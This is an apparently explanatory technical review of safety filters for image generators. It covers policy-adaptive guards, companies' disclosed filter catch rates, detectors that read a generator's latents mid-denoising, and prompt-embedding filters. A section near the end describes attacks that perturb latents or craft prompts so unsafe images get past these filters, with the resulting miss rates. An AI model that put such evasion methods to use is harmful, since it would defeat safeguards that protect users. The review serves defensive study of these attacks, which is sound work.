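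LlavaGuard (2024), an early guard of this kind, lets an operator adjust the list of forbidden subjects. Later models accept more varied policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduces SafeGuard-VL, which learns to describe unsafe content before it learns to judge it against a policy. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, presents a model that checks an image against each active rule in turn and identifies the rule the image violates. The model can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Its training data include the same content under edited rules, so an unsafe example can become safe when a rule gains an exemption.

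For a fixed policy, such a guard still divides images into those it blocks and those it releases. The boundary has no simple prescribed shape and should move when the policy changes, so the guard doesn't rely on unsafe images occupying one fixed region. It still needs features that contain the facts its policies refer to.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards correctly change their judgments of an image when the policy changes. They combined risk categories with settings to create 28 policies. For example, a policy for medical education permits some nudity that a policy for families forbids. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained exposed body parts or a medical context, and a program applied each policy's rules to those facts. The test has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, 262 of which are safe under some policies and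 unsafe under others.

The main measure uses pairs of cases with the same image and opposite labels, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both cases right. A filter that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero however good its features are. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, scored 3.2%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a general model from Google, scored 50.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard model scored 72.1%.

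Song and colleagues trained that model on similar pairs. Let $s_+$ be the model's "unsafe" score for an image under a policy that forbids it, and $s_-$ its score for the same image under a policy that allows it. One part of the training loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (s_+ - s_-)\big)$$

This term is zero once the first score exceeds the second by a margin $m$, and otherwise pushes them apart. Removing it lowered the model's F1, a measure of accuracy, from 0.77 to 0.59. With it, F1 was 0.87 on the kinds of policy used in training but only 0.67 on new ones.

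A guard that reads a policy still depends on its image encoder, because the language model receives the picture only through the encoder's output. If the encoder loses a detail, the language model can't recover it, even with a more detailed policy that describes what to look for.

The published errors are consistent with this limit but don't prove that encoders cause them. Song and colleagues found that many models handle nudity and violence more easily than regulated goods, brands, personal information and text inside images, which depend on finer details. Qu and colleagues report that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. In both studies, the encoder may have lost the detail, or the language model may have failed to use it. The language model's failure to use available detail probably explains many errors on the policy test. PolicyShiftGuard started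 from a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that scored 4.8% on the paired cases. Training raised the score to 72.1%, which suggests that the features already contained much of the necessary information, unless training also improved the encoder.

Flexible filters can be less accurate than specialized ones when the policy is stable. OpenAI says in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which concerns text, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning also takes time. In tests by Song and colleagues, GuardReasoner-VL-7B took 3.3 seconds per decision, while PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which answers in about five tokens, took 0.16 seconds.

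### The accuracy of current guards

Papers on image guards mostly report F1, which combines misses and false alarms in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of unsafe images that the filter blocks, $FP$ the number of benign images it blocks, and $FN$ the number of unsafe images it releases. A perfect filter has an F1 of 1. F1 depends strongly on how common unsafe images are. A filter that misses 5% of unsafe images and blocks 5% of benign ones has an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced test set, but only 0.28 if 1% of the images are unsafe.

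A useless filter can also get a decent F1 score. A filter that blocks every image in a balanced set has an F1 of 0.67. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model that Song and colleagues tested, had an F1 of 0.66 on familiar policies but was right in only 50% of cases, about as often as a filter that blocks everything.

*SingGuard* compares guards on six collections of images without any accompanying text. These are some of the F1 scores:

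| Model | Pornography | Hateful memes | Weapons | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-4B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

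SingGuard-4B has the best average in the comparison, but its developers trained it on other images from some of the same collections, which gave it an advantage over models that had not been trained on them. Hateful memes were difficult for every model because their meaning often depends on the picture and text together. On the violence collection, LLaVAShield and all three versions of SingGuard scored a perfect 1.00, and LlavaGuard scored 0.99. The violence results therefore can't show which of the four models with perfect scores has the better features.

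Low scores also need careful interpretation. Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of only 0.0025 on weapons, but it seems more likely that its policy allows ordinary pictures of weapons than that its encoder can't represent them. Scores for the same model can differ widely between papers. GuardReasoner-VL has an F1 of 0.84 on UnsafeBench in *SingGuard*, but between 0.39 and 0.48 in the tests of Song and colleagues. The instructions and policy that researchers give a guard may matter as much as the choice of guard.

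### What companies disclose about their output filters

OpenAI's filter for finished images is also a model that reasons about written policies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of this filter on 3,112 images, generated from prompts designed to produce forbidden content. A grading model judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 were unsafe. OpenAI then measured how many of these its image filter and its prompt filter would each have caught. It repeated the test in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons before it generates an image.

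The last column of the table shows how many unsafe images the two filters would catch together if their misses were independent. These numbers come from each filter's separate catch rate and the formula for joined filters.

| Mode | Unsafe images | Caught by image filter | Caught by prompt filter | Caught by either | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 685 | 87.3% | 77.2% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
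| Thinking | 464 | 76.9% | 47.8% | 87.5% | 88.0% |

For this set of prompts, the two filters' misses were nearly independent. The correlation between them was about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode, so the prompt filter caught unsafe images at nearly the same rate whether or not the image filter had missed them.

The image filter caught a smaller share of the unsafe images in thinking mode than in instant mode. In thinking mode, the generator turns many forbidden requests into acceptable pictures, and only 6.7% of its images were unsafe, compared with 22.0% in instant mode. The remaining unsafe images were probably subtler on average. A filter's miss rate can therefore rise when the generator improves, even if fewer unsafe images reach users.

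The catch rates may be too high, because any unsafe images that both the filter and the grading model missed were not counted. OpenAI also did not publish a false alarm rate with these results. A filter that blocked 87.3% of all images at random would catch the same share of unsafe ones, so the catch rate alone does not establish that safe and unsafe images separate at all.

OpenAI's earlier *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) did report excessive refusals. When the company used its filters on prompts and images, 4.5% of the relevant test cases had unsafe output and 5.9% had an excessive refusal. When the chat model could also refuse requests, unsafe outputs fell to 2.9%, but excessive refusals rose to 14.4%. These figures cover combinations of safeguards, so they don't give the false alarm rate of the image filter alone.

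For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reported only the outcome of the whole safety system. An unsafe image would have reached the user for 1.09% of adversarial prompts with the Sunburst model and 1.41% with the Flare model. The rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64% in the same test but about 0.9% in that system's own card, so figures from different cards are not directly comparable. The differences between the three models in the new test were not statistically significant.

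Small error rates still affect many people. OpenAI says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that users create 4 billion images a week. If a filter checked that many benign images each week with a hypothetical false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would block 4 million of them.

Outside researchers tested two other commercial generators in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026). The report's project page gives safe rates on the T2ISafety benchmark of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro often modified prompts to produce a safer picture. Seedream relied more on blocking, and the images that got past its filters tended to be highly toxic or disturbing. The safe rates reflect each generator and all its safeguards together, so they don't measure an output filter's errors separately.

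### Test scores as evidence of separation

A good score on an ordinary test set does establish something about separation. A filter's miss and false alarm rates give a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the two classes in the test, and for a balanced test set F1 gives one as well:

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 3 - \frac{2}{F_1}$$

A given F1 guarantees the least total variation distance (TV) between unsafe and benign images when the filter catches every unsafe image and makes all its errors on benign ones. In that case, apart from sampling error, an F1 of 0.91 implies a TV of at least 0.80, while an F1 of 0.67 gives no lower bound above zero. The bound applies to the encoder's features as well as to the images. The best guards' scores on pornography and weapons are therefore strong evidence that the features of these images differ from those of the benign images in the same collections.

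A vision-language guard can compute a complicated function of its features, so its success doesn't show that a flat boundary in the same feature space would separate safe images from unsafe ones. It is even weaker evidence that cones around the embeddings of a few phrases would.

Test sets also tend to leave out images that are hard to label. Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 images and excluded 2,786, mainly because they were too blurry or unclear to classify. Agreement among their annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. SingGuard's own benchmark uses only labels that several models agreed on. These steps make the labels more reliable, but they also remove some of the images a filter would be most likely to misclassify.

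The choice of benign test images matters just as much. A guard can catch nearly every unsafe image by blocking anything that resembles one, and its score will barely drop if the test includes few benign medical, artistic or educational images. For this reason, about 68% of the image and multimodal examples in SingGuard's benchmark are benign but sensitive. A stricter test would use minimal pairs, which are nearly identical images where one is safe and the other is unsafe.

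## Filters that read the generator's inner state

In-generation detection works only if benign and unsafe images already have different features partway through denoising. Researchers have trained filters on features from this stage, including the noise the network predicts, the attention between image regions and words, and the one-step estimate of the finished latent.

### How much the early steps decide

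Noise hides small details much better than large shapes. Suppose a latent gives the image a weight of 0.2 and the noise a weight of 0.98, and a large object differs from its background by 1. The object changes each cell by only 0.2, which is hard to notice in noise with a standard deviation of 0.98. But averaging over a block of 16 by 16 cells cancels much of the noise and reduces its standard deviation to 0.06, so an object that fills the block stands out by more than three standard deviations. An object that covers only four cells would stay hidden, because averaging over so few cells cancels too little of the noise.

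The network can therefore predict large shapes early in denoising and adds the details later. This fits the earlier example in which a single step with a prompt about blood left blood in the final picture. Liu and colleagues also measured how strongly each region of a latent matched the word "sexual" while the generator drew a naked woman. The regions containing the woman stood out within the first ten steps.

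Other content can still change much later. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment that started Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a harmless prompt and switched partway through to an unsafe version of the same scene, for example from a clothed person to a nude one. The experiment also altered the latent slightly to push the result toward unsafe content. Without a safeguard, 60% of the final images were unsafe when the switch came with 35 of the 50 steps left, 72% with 25 left and 65% with 15 left. A filter that checked only at step 10 would have examined a latent from the harmless prompt.

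Users of a hosted service can't normally change the prompt during generation, and because the latent was also altered, it's hard to say how much the new prompt contributed. Still, the result suggests that an image's composition settles earlier than some of the details that determine whether a policy allows the image.

### Predicted noise

Yang, Shi and colleagues call their method In-Generation Detection (IGD). It reads the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at the fifth of 50 steps. Rearranging the forward noising equation shows why this noise contains information about the picture:

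$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\hat{z}_0}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the current latent and $\hat{z}_0$ is the one-step estimate of the finished latent. The predicted noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ is what remains of the current latent after subtracting the estimated picture, apart from a scaling factor. Early in denoising, it consists mostly of the random numbers from the seed, with a faint negative of the picture. A network with five fully connected layers takes all the values of the predicted noise as input, and its output determines whether the generator is stopped.

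The reported accuracy of 92.45% is the average of two tests. IGD correctly classified 90.96% of ordinary prompts in the first and 93.94% of prompts altered by attack programs to get past other safeguards in the second. The first test used 647 unsafe prompts from I2P and 647 benign captions from COCO, the same two sources as the training data, so differences between the sources unrelated to safety may have raised the score.

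The labels are a more serious problem, because they depend on the prompt and not on the picture. Every I2P prompt counts as unsafe and every COCO caption as benign. Yet Liu and colleagues found that only 32.28% of the images they generated from I2P prompts were unsafe. A perfect image filter would release the other 67.72%, and each of those decisions would count as a miss under IGD's labels. Even if the filter released every COCO image, its accuracy in this test would be only 66%.

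IGD flagged about 90% of the I2P prompts. If 32 of every 100 resulting images were unsafe, at least 58 of the 68 benign images would be flagged, a false alarm rate of at least 85% on benign images from these prompts. The true share of unsafe images may differ, because Liu and colleagues used a different generator, Stable Diffusion XL. But *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* reports that 41% of images from I2P prompts were unsafe with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which would still give a false alarm rate of at least 83%.

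IGD's accuracy at different steps also suggests that it relies heavily on the prompt. Accuracy fell from 90.96% at step 5 to 80.76% at step 15, then rose to 90.26% at step 50. A classifier that recognized the emerging picture should improve as the picture becomes clearer. The prompt's overall effect on the predicted noise may be easiest to detect early, and the picture itself easiest to detect at the end. With only 2,800 training examples, however, some of the variation could be due to chance or to how well each classifier trained.

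Sentence style alone probably doesn't explain IGD's accuracy. The classifier was right 89.70% of the time on prompts from 4chan, a web forum known for toxic posts, and the researchers who collected these prompts had selected ones with a sentence structure similar to COCO captions. IGD therefore seems to detect something about the subject of a request. The paper's t-SNE plots are consistent with this. They show the predicted noise for bicycles separate from the noise for both boats and nudity, although such plots can exaggerate clusters.

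Even by its own labels, IGD would produce many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the ordinary unsafe prompts, it blocked 26.12% of the COCO captions. If 1% of requests were unsafe, only about 3.5% of the requests it blocked would be unsafe. Accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. A three-layer version had an AUROC of 0.965, slightly higher than the five-layer version, but an accuracy of only 50.15%. It ranked the prompts well, but its threshold classified nearly all of them the same way.

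### Attention to unsafe words

Liu and colleagues avoid the labeling problem by labeling each generated image instead of its prompt. Their filter, Wukong, uses the generator's existing cross-attention layers. Normally, one matrix in such a layer, $W_Q$, converts each image region into a vector called a query, and another, $W_K$, converts each word into a vector called a key. The product of a query and a key measures how relevant the word is to the region.

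Wukong reuses both matrices but swaps their roles. Let $E$ contain the embeddings of seven words for unsafe subjects, and let $\varphi$ contain the features of the image regions at the tenth denoising step. The filter computes

$$Q = E W_K, \qquad K = \varphi W_Q, \qquad V = \varphi W_V$$

$$F = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query. The softmax function converts the scores for each unsafe word into positive weights that add up to 1, so each row of $F$ is a weighted average over the image regions. Only $W_V$ and the layers after this step need training. The later layers convert each row into a probability, and the filter stops the generator if any of the seven probabilities exceeds 0.5.

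Suppose an image has three regions, and their scores for "sexual" are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first region dominates the result. A plain average would give it a weight of 0.33. The difference is larger in practice, because the attention maps in the paper have 4,096 regions and an unsafe object may occupy only a few of them.

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the filter to measure how much each contributes. On their own test set, the full version had an AUROC of 0.955. This fell to 0.865 when they replaced attention with a plain average, and to 0.781 when they removed the trained layers that transform $F$ before classification. The generator's attention therefore helps to find unsafe content, but a simple classifier on the attention features separates benign and unsafe images much less well than one with additional trained layers.

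The test set, Wukong-demons, contains 76,400 images that Stable Diffusion XL made from 7,640 prompts, with ten seeds for each. A vision-language model labeled the images. It found that 54.29% were unsafe, and that 90.26% of the prompts led to at least one unsafe image. To catch every unsafe image in this set, a filter that reads only the prompt would have to block all the images from those prompts, including 79% of all the benign ones. Wukong does better because its features also depend on the seed:

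| Test set | Images that are unsafe | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten | AUROC of Wukong | AUROC of the best text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong-demons | 54.29% | 90.26% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| CoPro | 21.35% | 56.14% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| I2P | 32.28% | 82.77% | 0.88 | 0.82 |

CoPro consists of prompts written by a language model, including safe versions with the unsafe terms replaced. Wukong was not trained on CoPro or I2P. Its AUROC was above 0.7 on all three sets at the first denoising step and peaked within the first ten steps.

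These scores may overstate performance on difficult cases. Liu and colleagues added COCO captions to both the training and the test data, and images from such captions are probably easy to recognize as benign. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the benign images in the I2P test came from COCO and that Wukong ranked all of these below every unsafe image. An overall AUROC of 0.88 would then mean an AUROC of about 0.75 on the remaining images. A stricter test would compare benign and unsafe images from the same prompt, so that the wording could not help the filter. The dataset's seeds and labels make this possible.

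Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of filters for finished images, but they compared it only with text filters. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy an operator loses by checking at step 10 instead of waiting for the finished image.

### The one-step estimate

The Alibaba researchers behind *InGuard* did make that comparison, using the one-step estimate. In flow matching, $x_0$ is the starting noise, $x_1$ is the finished latent, and the time $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Training mixes the two along a straight line:

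$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

The velocity along this line is $v = x_1 - x_0$. If we multiply it by the remaining time and add the result to the current latent, the noise cancels out:

$$x_t + (1-t)\,v = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0 + (1-t)(x_1 - x_0) = x_1$$

For example, if a cell has a value of 0.3 at $t = 0.4$ and the network predicts a velocity of 1.5, the estimate of its final value is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1.2$. The generator has to predict the velocity anyway, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation.

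The result is exact only if the predicted velocity is exact. Many images are compatible with the same noisy latent, and the network learns roughly the average of their velocities. If a cell ends at 1 in half of these images and −1 in the other half, the estimate is 0, which is wrong in every case. Early estimates therefore tend to be blurry blends of possible pictures, and a blend of a clothed and a nude figure may not closely resemble either one.

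Older diffusion models, which predict noise instead of velocity, have a corresponding formula:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Estimating the final image from a partly denoised one multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sqrt{(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)/\bar{\alpha}_t}$, which is about 4.9 when $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.04 and 1.7 when it is 0.25. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* decoded such estimates and compared them with the final images using CLIP. The cosine similarity rose steadily and had passed 0.90 by the time 15 of the 50 steps remained.

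InGuard's latent detector applies an image classifier with 88.6 million parameters to the one-step estimate. Its developers replaced the classifier's first layer, which expects red, green and blue values, with one that accepts the channels of a latent. They first trained the modified classifier to produce the same features from a latent as an ordinary image classifier produces from the corresponding picture. Preparing latents for this stage is quick, because the VAE encoder converts an existing photograph in 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. The developers then trained the classifier to recognize pornography, gore and five forbidden cartoon characters from the latents of generated images, which take 5 to 28 seconds each to generate.

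The first stage mainly reduces the number of labeled images the detector needs. For Z-Image-Turbo, one of the five generators, a detector trained with the first stage had an average F1 of 0.902 with 5,000 labeled examples. Without that stage, the detector needed 20,000 examples to reach 0.903. With 50,000 examples, the first stage improved F1 by no more than 0.01 on any of the generators.

The researchers then compared the latent detector, run after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps, with a classifier of the same design that read finished images. The latent detector's average F1 was lower by 0.26 percentage points on Z-Image-Turbo, 0.38 on FLUX.2-klein, 0.83 on Qwen-Image, 0.90 on HunyuanImage and 1.71 on InternVL-U. So for these generators and this policy, the one-step estimate about halfway through denoising contains nearly as much usable information about safety as the finished image.

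This comparison is stronger evidence than IGD's accuracy because both classifiers were trained for the same task and the labels describe the images. The data also include borderline pictures, such as suggestive poses without nudity. A vision-language model assigned the labels, and a manual check of about 1,000 images found that more than 98% of the labels were correct. However, the average covers three broad categories, so it could hide a larger loss for small details.

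### One detector for several generators

The *InGuard* researchers trained a separate latent detector for each generator. Yang, Fan and colleagues instead tried to build a single detector for many generators in *FLOWGUARD*. To give it a common input, they convert each latent $z$ into a small picture $\hat{x}$ with a linear formula:

$$\hat{x} = Wz + b$$

$W$ and $b$ are chosen to minimize the squared difference between $\hat{x}$ and the output of the generator's own VAE decoder. Each generator needs its own $W$ and $b$, but fitting them requires no safety labels, and 100 examples are enough to produce recognizable pictures. The smallest version has 12 parameters, one weight for each combination of the four latent channels and three colors.

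The pictures are still noisy, so FlowGuard applies a low-pass filter. It uses a Fourier transform to express each picture as a sum of waves, then removes the waves that vary rapidly from pixel to pixel. Like the average over 16 by 16 cells, this suppresses noise more than it suppresses large shapes. It also removes small details, which could include those that make an image unsafe.

The classifier trains first on nearly finished pictures and gradually moves on to noisier ones. Its F1 rose from about 0.75 on early denoising steps to 0.95 near the end. A version trained at only one noise level peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25, then fell to 0.67 at step 49, even though the pictures were much clearer by then. A boundary that works at one step may therefore fail at another unless the training data cover both.

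Yang, Fan and colleagues trained the detector on five generators and tested it on four others, for which they fitted only the linear formula. People labeled the test images. These are the results at step 20 of 50:

| Generator | Used in training | F1 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five generators (range) | Yes | 0.86–0.90 | 7–12% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 0.88 | 13% |
| Z-Image | No | 0.87 | 15% |
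| Stable Diffusion XL | No | 0.74 | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 0.74 | 35% |

The detector therefore missed few unsafe images from two of the new generators, but missed about a third of those from the other two. Training on related generators didn't guarantee success, since the training set included two other versions of Stable Diffusion. The F1 for Qwen-Image was high partly because the test had 496 unsafe images and only 200 benign ones. A filter that blocked everything would have had an F1 of 0.83. The published precision and miss rate imply that FlowGuard blocked about 27% of the benign images.

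The paper reports that FlowGuard's F1 is more than 30% higher than that of existing methods. But the researchers compared it with classifiers for finished images, which they ran on the noisy images from step 20 without retraining. One of these classifiers, Falconsai, flagged every image. The comparison therefore doesn't show that FlowGuard's features are better than those of Wukong, IGD or a well-trained filter for finished images.

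### InGuard as a complete system

An operator usually cares more about the whole safety system than about one classifier. *InGuard* compares its full system, which blocks or alters risky prompts before the latent check, with an "outer guardrail" made up of a separate text classifier and a classifier for finished images. One measure is the safety rate, the share of all requests that don't lead to the release of an unsafe image. The other is the benign disturbance rate, the share of benign requests that the system blocks or whose image it alters so that it no longer matches the prompt.

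| Generator | Safety with no filter | Safety, outer / InGuard | Disturbance, outer / InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% / 98.23% | 9.93% / 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image | 47.66% | 98.76% / 98.78% | 10.63% / 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage | 44.26% | 97.90% / 97.90% | 9.33% / 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.72% | 97.02% / 98.59% | 10.05% / 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% / 98.15% | 9.45% / 3.14% |

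The safety rates make the system look better than its miss rates do. About half of the requests would have led to a benign image without any filter, and blocked requests count as safe, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. With Z-Image-Turbo, 49.03% of requests led to an unsafe image without a filter and 1.77% did with InGuard, so the whole system missed roughly 3.6% of the unsafe cases. The same calculation gives between 2.3% and 3.8% for the other generators.

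InGuard's lower disturbance rate may have causes other than better separation. The outer guardrail can only block a suspicious request, whereas InGuard can alter it and still return a picture that matches the prompt. InGuard's thresholds for blocking a prompt also varied by generator, while the outer guardrail's did not. The experiment does not show how much each component contributed.

The definition of a benign request also favors low disturbance rates. It requires both a safe prompt and a safe picture, which excludes risky prompts that happen to produce safe pictures. Such requests are common. The prompt classifier flagged 39.29% of all requests for which Z-Image-Turbo would have produced a safe picture. In a separate test on that generator, the latent detector alone had a disturbance rate of 9.40%. The whole system includes the same kind of detector but had a rate of only 2.63%, so the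 two tests probably counted different sets of benign requests. An operator whose users often write suggestive but permissible prompts can expect more disturbance than the system comparison implies.

### What a detector learns from one policy

Each detector also learned the policy in its training labels. *InGuard* counts any visible blood as gore but allows a fight without blood. Wukong has a category for violence in general, so it could flag the same fight. A vision-language model labeled FlowGuard's training images, with instructions to treat an image as unsafe if there was any reasonable doubt. A detector could therefore separate benign and unsafe images well under one of these policies and make many errors under another with the same features.

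The results of Wukong, FlowGuard and InGuard support the claim that a classifier can learn to separate benign and unsafe images partway through denoising, for a particular policy and for generators like those in its training data. They don't support the idea of one unsafe region shared by all generators and policies, because the layout of the latent changes from one generator to the next, FlowGuard's miss rate nearly tripled on some new generators, and none of the studies tested a trained detector under a new policy. All of the features come from a denoising process, so the results provide little evidence about autoregressive generators.

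### Attacks on the filter

Most of these studies either left out attacks or used prompts designed to defeat other safeguards.

| Method | When it checks | Source of the test labels | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Step 5 of 50 | The prompt's dataset | Prompts designed against other safeguards |
| Wukong | Step 10 of 50 | Vision-language model | Prompts designed against other safeguards |
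| FlowGuard | Step 20 of 50 in the main test | People | None |
| InGuard | After 44–50% of the steps | Vision-language model | None |
| Latent probe | Every fifth step of 50 | Two image filters | Adaptive attacks |

Prompts that hide their meaning from a text filter still have to make the generator draw unsafe content, so a filter that reads the latent has an advantage. Wukong's AUROC on three collections of such prompts was 0.83, 0.88 and 0.92, while the best text filter scored between 0.58 and 0.65. IGD's accuracy was between 93% and 95% on both the altered prompts and the originals. But these attacks weren't designed to change the predicted noise or the attention features, so the results don't show how either filter would perform against attacks that were.

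The latent probe in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* is the only one of the five that its developers tested with adaptive attacks. It is a small convolutional network that takes the one-step estimate as input. It is trained to predict a score that combines the outputs of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation model on the decoded picture. Running the probe is much faster than running both filters, but it also learns their mistakes.

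Because the probe helps train the component that steers the denoising, that component might learn to lower the probe's score without making the image safer. To check this, the researchers retested the probe on images the trained component had steered. Its AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and its miss rate rose from 4% to 6%. The probe's results still mostly matched those of the two original filters, although this doesn't rule out errors that all three share.

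The attacks made small changes to the latent during denoising. Their effect grew as the researchers took more of the defense into account:

| Aim of the change to the latent | AUROC | Miss rate | Final images that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 4% | Not reported in this test |
| Make the final image unsafe | 0.91 | 9% | 28% |
| Make the image unsafe and keep the probe's score low | 0.87 | 13% | 31% |
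| Make the image unsafe despite both the probe and the steering | 0.83 | 17% | 35% |

The last column uses Q16, which was not used to train the probe. The strongest attack roughly quadrupled the miss rate, even with a limit on the size of the changes. This attack requires access to the latent, and someone with that much control over the generator could often switch the filter off. A customer of a hosted service can only choose the prompt and perhaps the seed, then see whether the service returns a picture. None of the five studies tested prompts optimized in this way against the in-generation filter.

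## Filters that read the prompt's embedding

A filter that reads only the prompt's embedding has to predict whether an image that doesn't exist yet will be unsafe. That depends partly on the generator. *InGuard* tested five generators on the same pornographic prompts and used a vision-language model to judge the images. The model found pornographic content in 30.5% of the images from FLUX.2-klein and 76.9% of those from HunyuanImage. The seed also affects the result, so studies of prompt filters usually test whether the filter recognizes an unsafe request rather than whether the resulting image would be unsafe.

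In CLIP's text encoder, each vector in the embedding depends only on its own word and the words before it. An end-of-text marker follows the last word, so its vector reflects the whole prompt. Many filters use this vector as a summary of the prompt.

### Matching prompts with forbidden concepts

A simple prompt filter compares this summary with concept vectors, much as Stable Diffusion's safety checker does with images. But the other words in the prompt also affect the summary, so they can hide the forbidden concept. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network to find the words that matter for each concept. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", the network's cross-attention layer can give most of the weight to "murdered".

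The network produces one vector, $h_c$, for the concept and another, $h_{p,c}$, for the prompt in relation to that concept. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if, for any concept $c$ on its blacklist,

$$1 - \cos(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold. An operator can add a concept to the blacklist without retraining the network.

To create training data, a language model wrote prompts about 578 harmful concepts and then rewrote each one without the harm, for example changing a prompt about murder to "a man gets kissed". Contrastive training then moves the vector for "murder" closer to the murder prompt's vector and away from the vectors of the harmless rewrite and of prompts about other concepts. CLIP's parameters stay fixed.

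The table compares the AUROC of Latent Guard with that of plain CLIP similarity between prompts and concepts:

| Test prompts | CLIP similarity | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a concept from the training data | 0.697 | 0.985 |
| Contain a synonym of such a concept | 0.587 | 0.914 |
| Contain a concept absent from the training data | 0.733 | 0.944 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts | 0.641 | 0.873 |
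| Unsafe prompts from I2P, safe captions from COCO | 0.299 | 0.749 |

Both methods start from the same encoder, so CLIP's features contained much of the information that Latent Guard uses, but plain cosine similarity extracted it poorly. On the last set it did worse than guessing, because it usually rated the harmless captions as closer to the forbidden concepts than the unsafe ones.

When Liu and colleagues left the harmless rewrites out of training, the AUROC for synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. However, the rewriting instructions asked for a "very positive" sentence, so the safe prompts differ from the unsafe ones in tone as well as content. The training data probably contain few prompts that are grim but may be allowed, such as a surgeon treating a stab wound.

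Latent Guard also needs a long blacklist. It classified 79.4% of the Unsafe Diffusion prompts correctly with all 578 concepts, but only 60.0% with a random half of them and 54.8% with a tenth. Unsafe prompts evidently don't all lie near a few central concepts, even after training has rearranged the features. But a classifier with the same architecture, trained to label prompts directly as safe or unsafe, reached only 73.7%, so the full list was more useful here than a single boundary between safe and unsafe prompts.

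A prompt that contains a forbidden concept doesn't always produce a forbidden image. Liu and colleagues generated images from the test prompts that explicitly contained harmful concepts, and Q16 and NudeNet flagged only 23.2% of them. These filters may have missed some unsafe images, but many of the prompts that Latent Guard should block probably produce images that a policy would allow.

### Features from inside the text encoder

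A filter can look for a general difference between benign and unsafe prompts instead of comparing prompts with concepts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics*, plotted the summary vectors of more than 35,000 prompts in two dimensions and found that the two classes overlapped heavily. The classes looked much more distinct in the outputs of some attention heads, which are components that collect information from certain words and pass it on. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers.

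A later layer can remove the difference between an unsafe prompt and a benign one. Suppose two heads output 1 and 0 for the unsafe prompt, and 0 and 1 for the benign one. If the encoder adds the two outputs, it gets 1 for both prompts. A filter that reads the heads separately can still tell the prompts apart.

HiddenGuard, the resulting filter, uses linear discriminant analysis to find a direction $u$ for each head:

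$$u = S^{-1}(\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{benign}})$$

The two averages $\mu$ come from labeled prompts, and $S$ describes how much the head's outputs vary within each class. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives less weight to features that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label. HiddenGuard then measures how far the output $c$ of each head extends along that head's direction, and averages the results over $L$ layers with $H$ heads each:

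$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{c^{l,h} \cdot u^{l,h}}{\lVert u^{l,h} \rVert}$$

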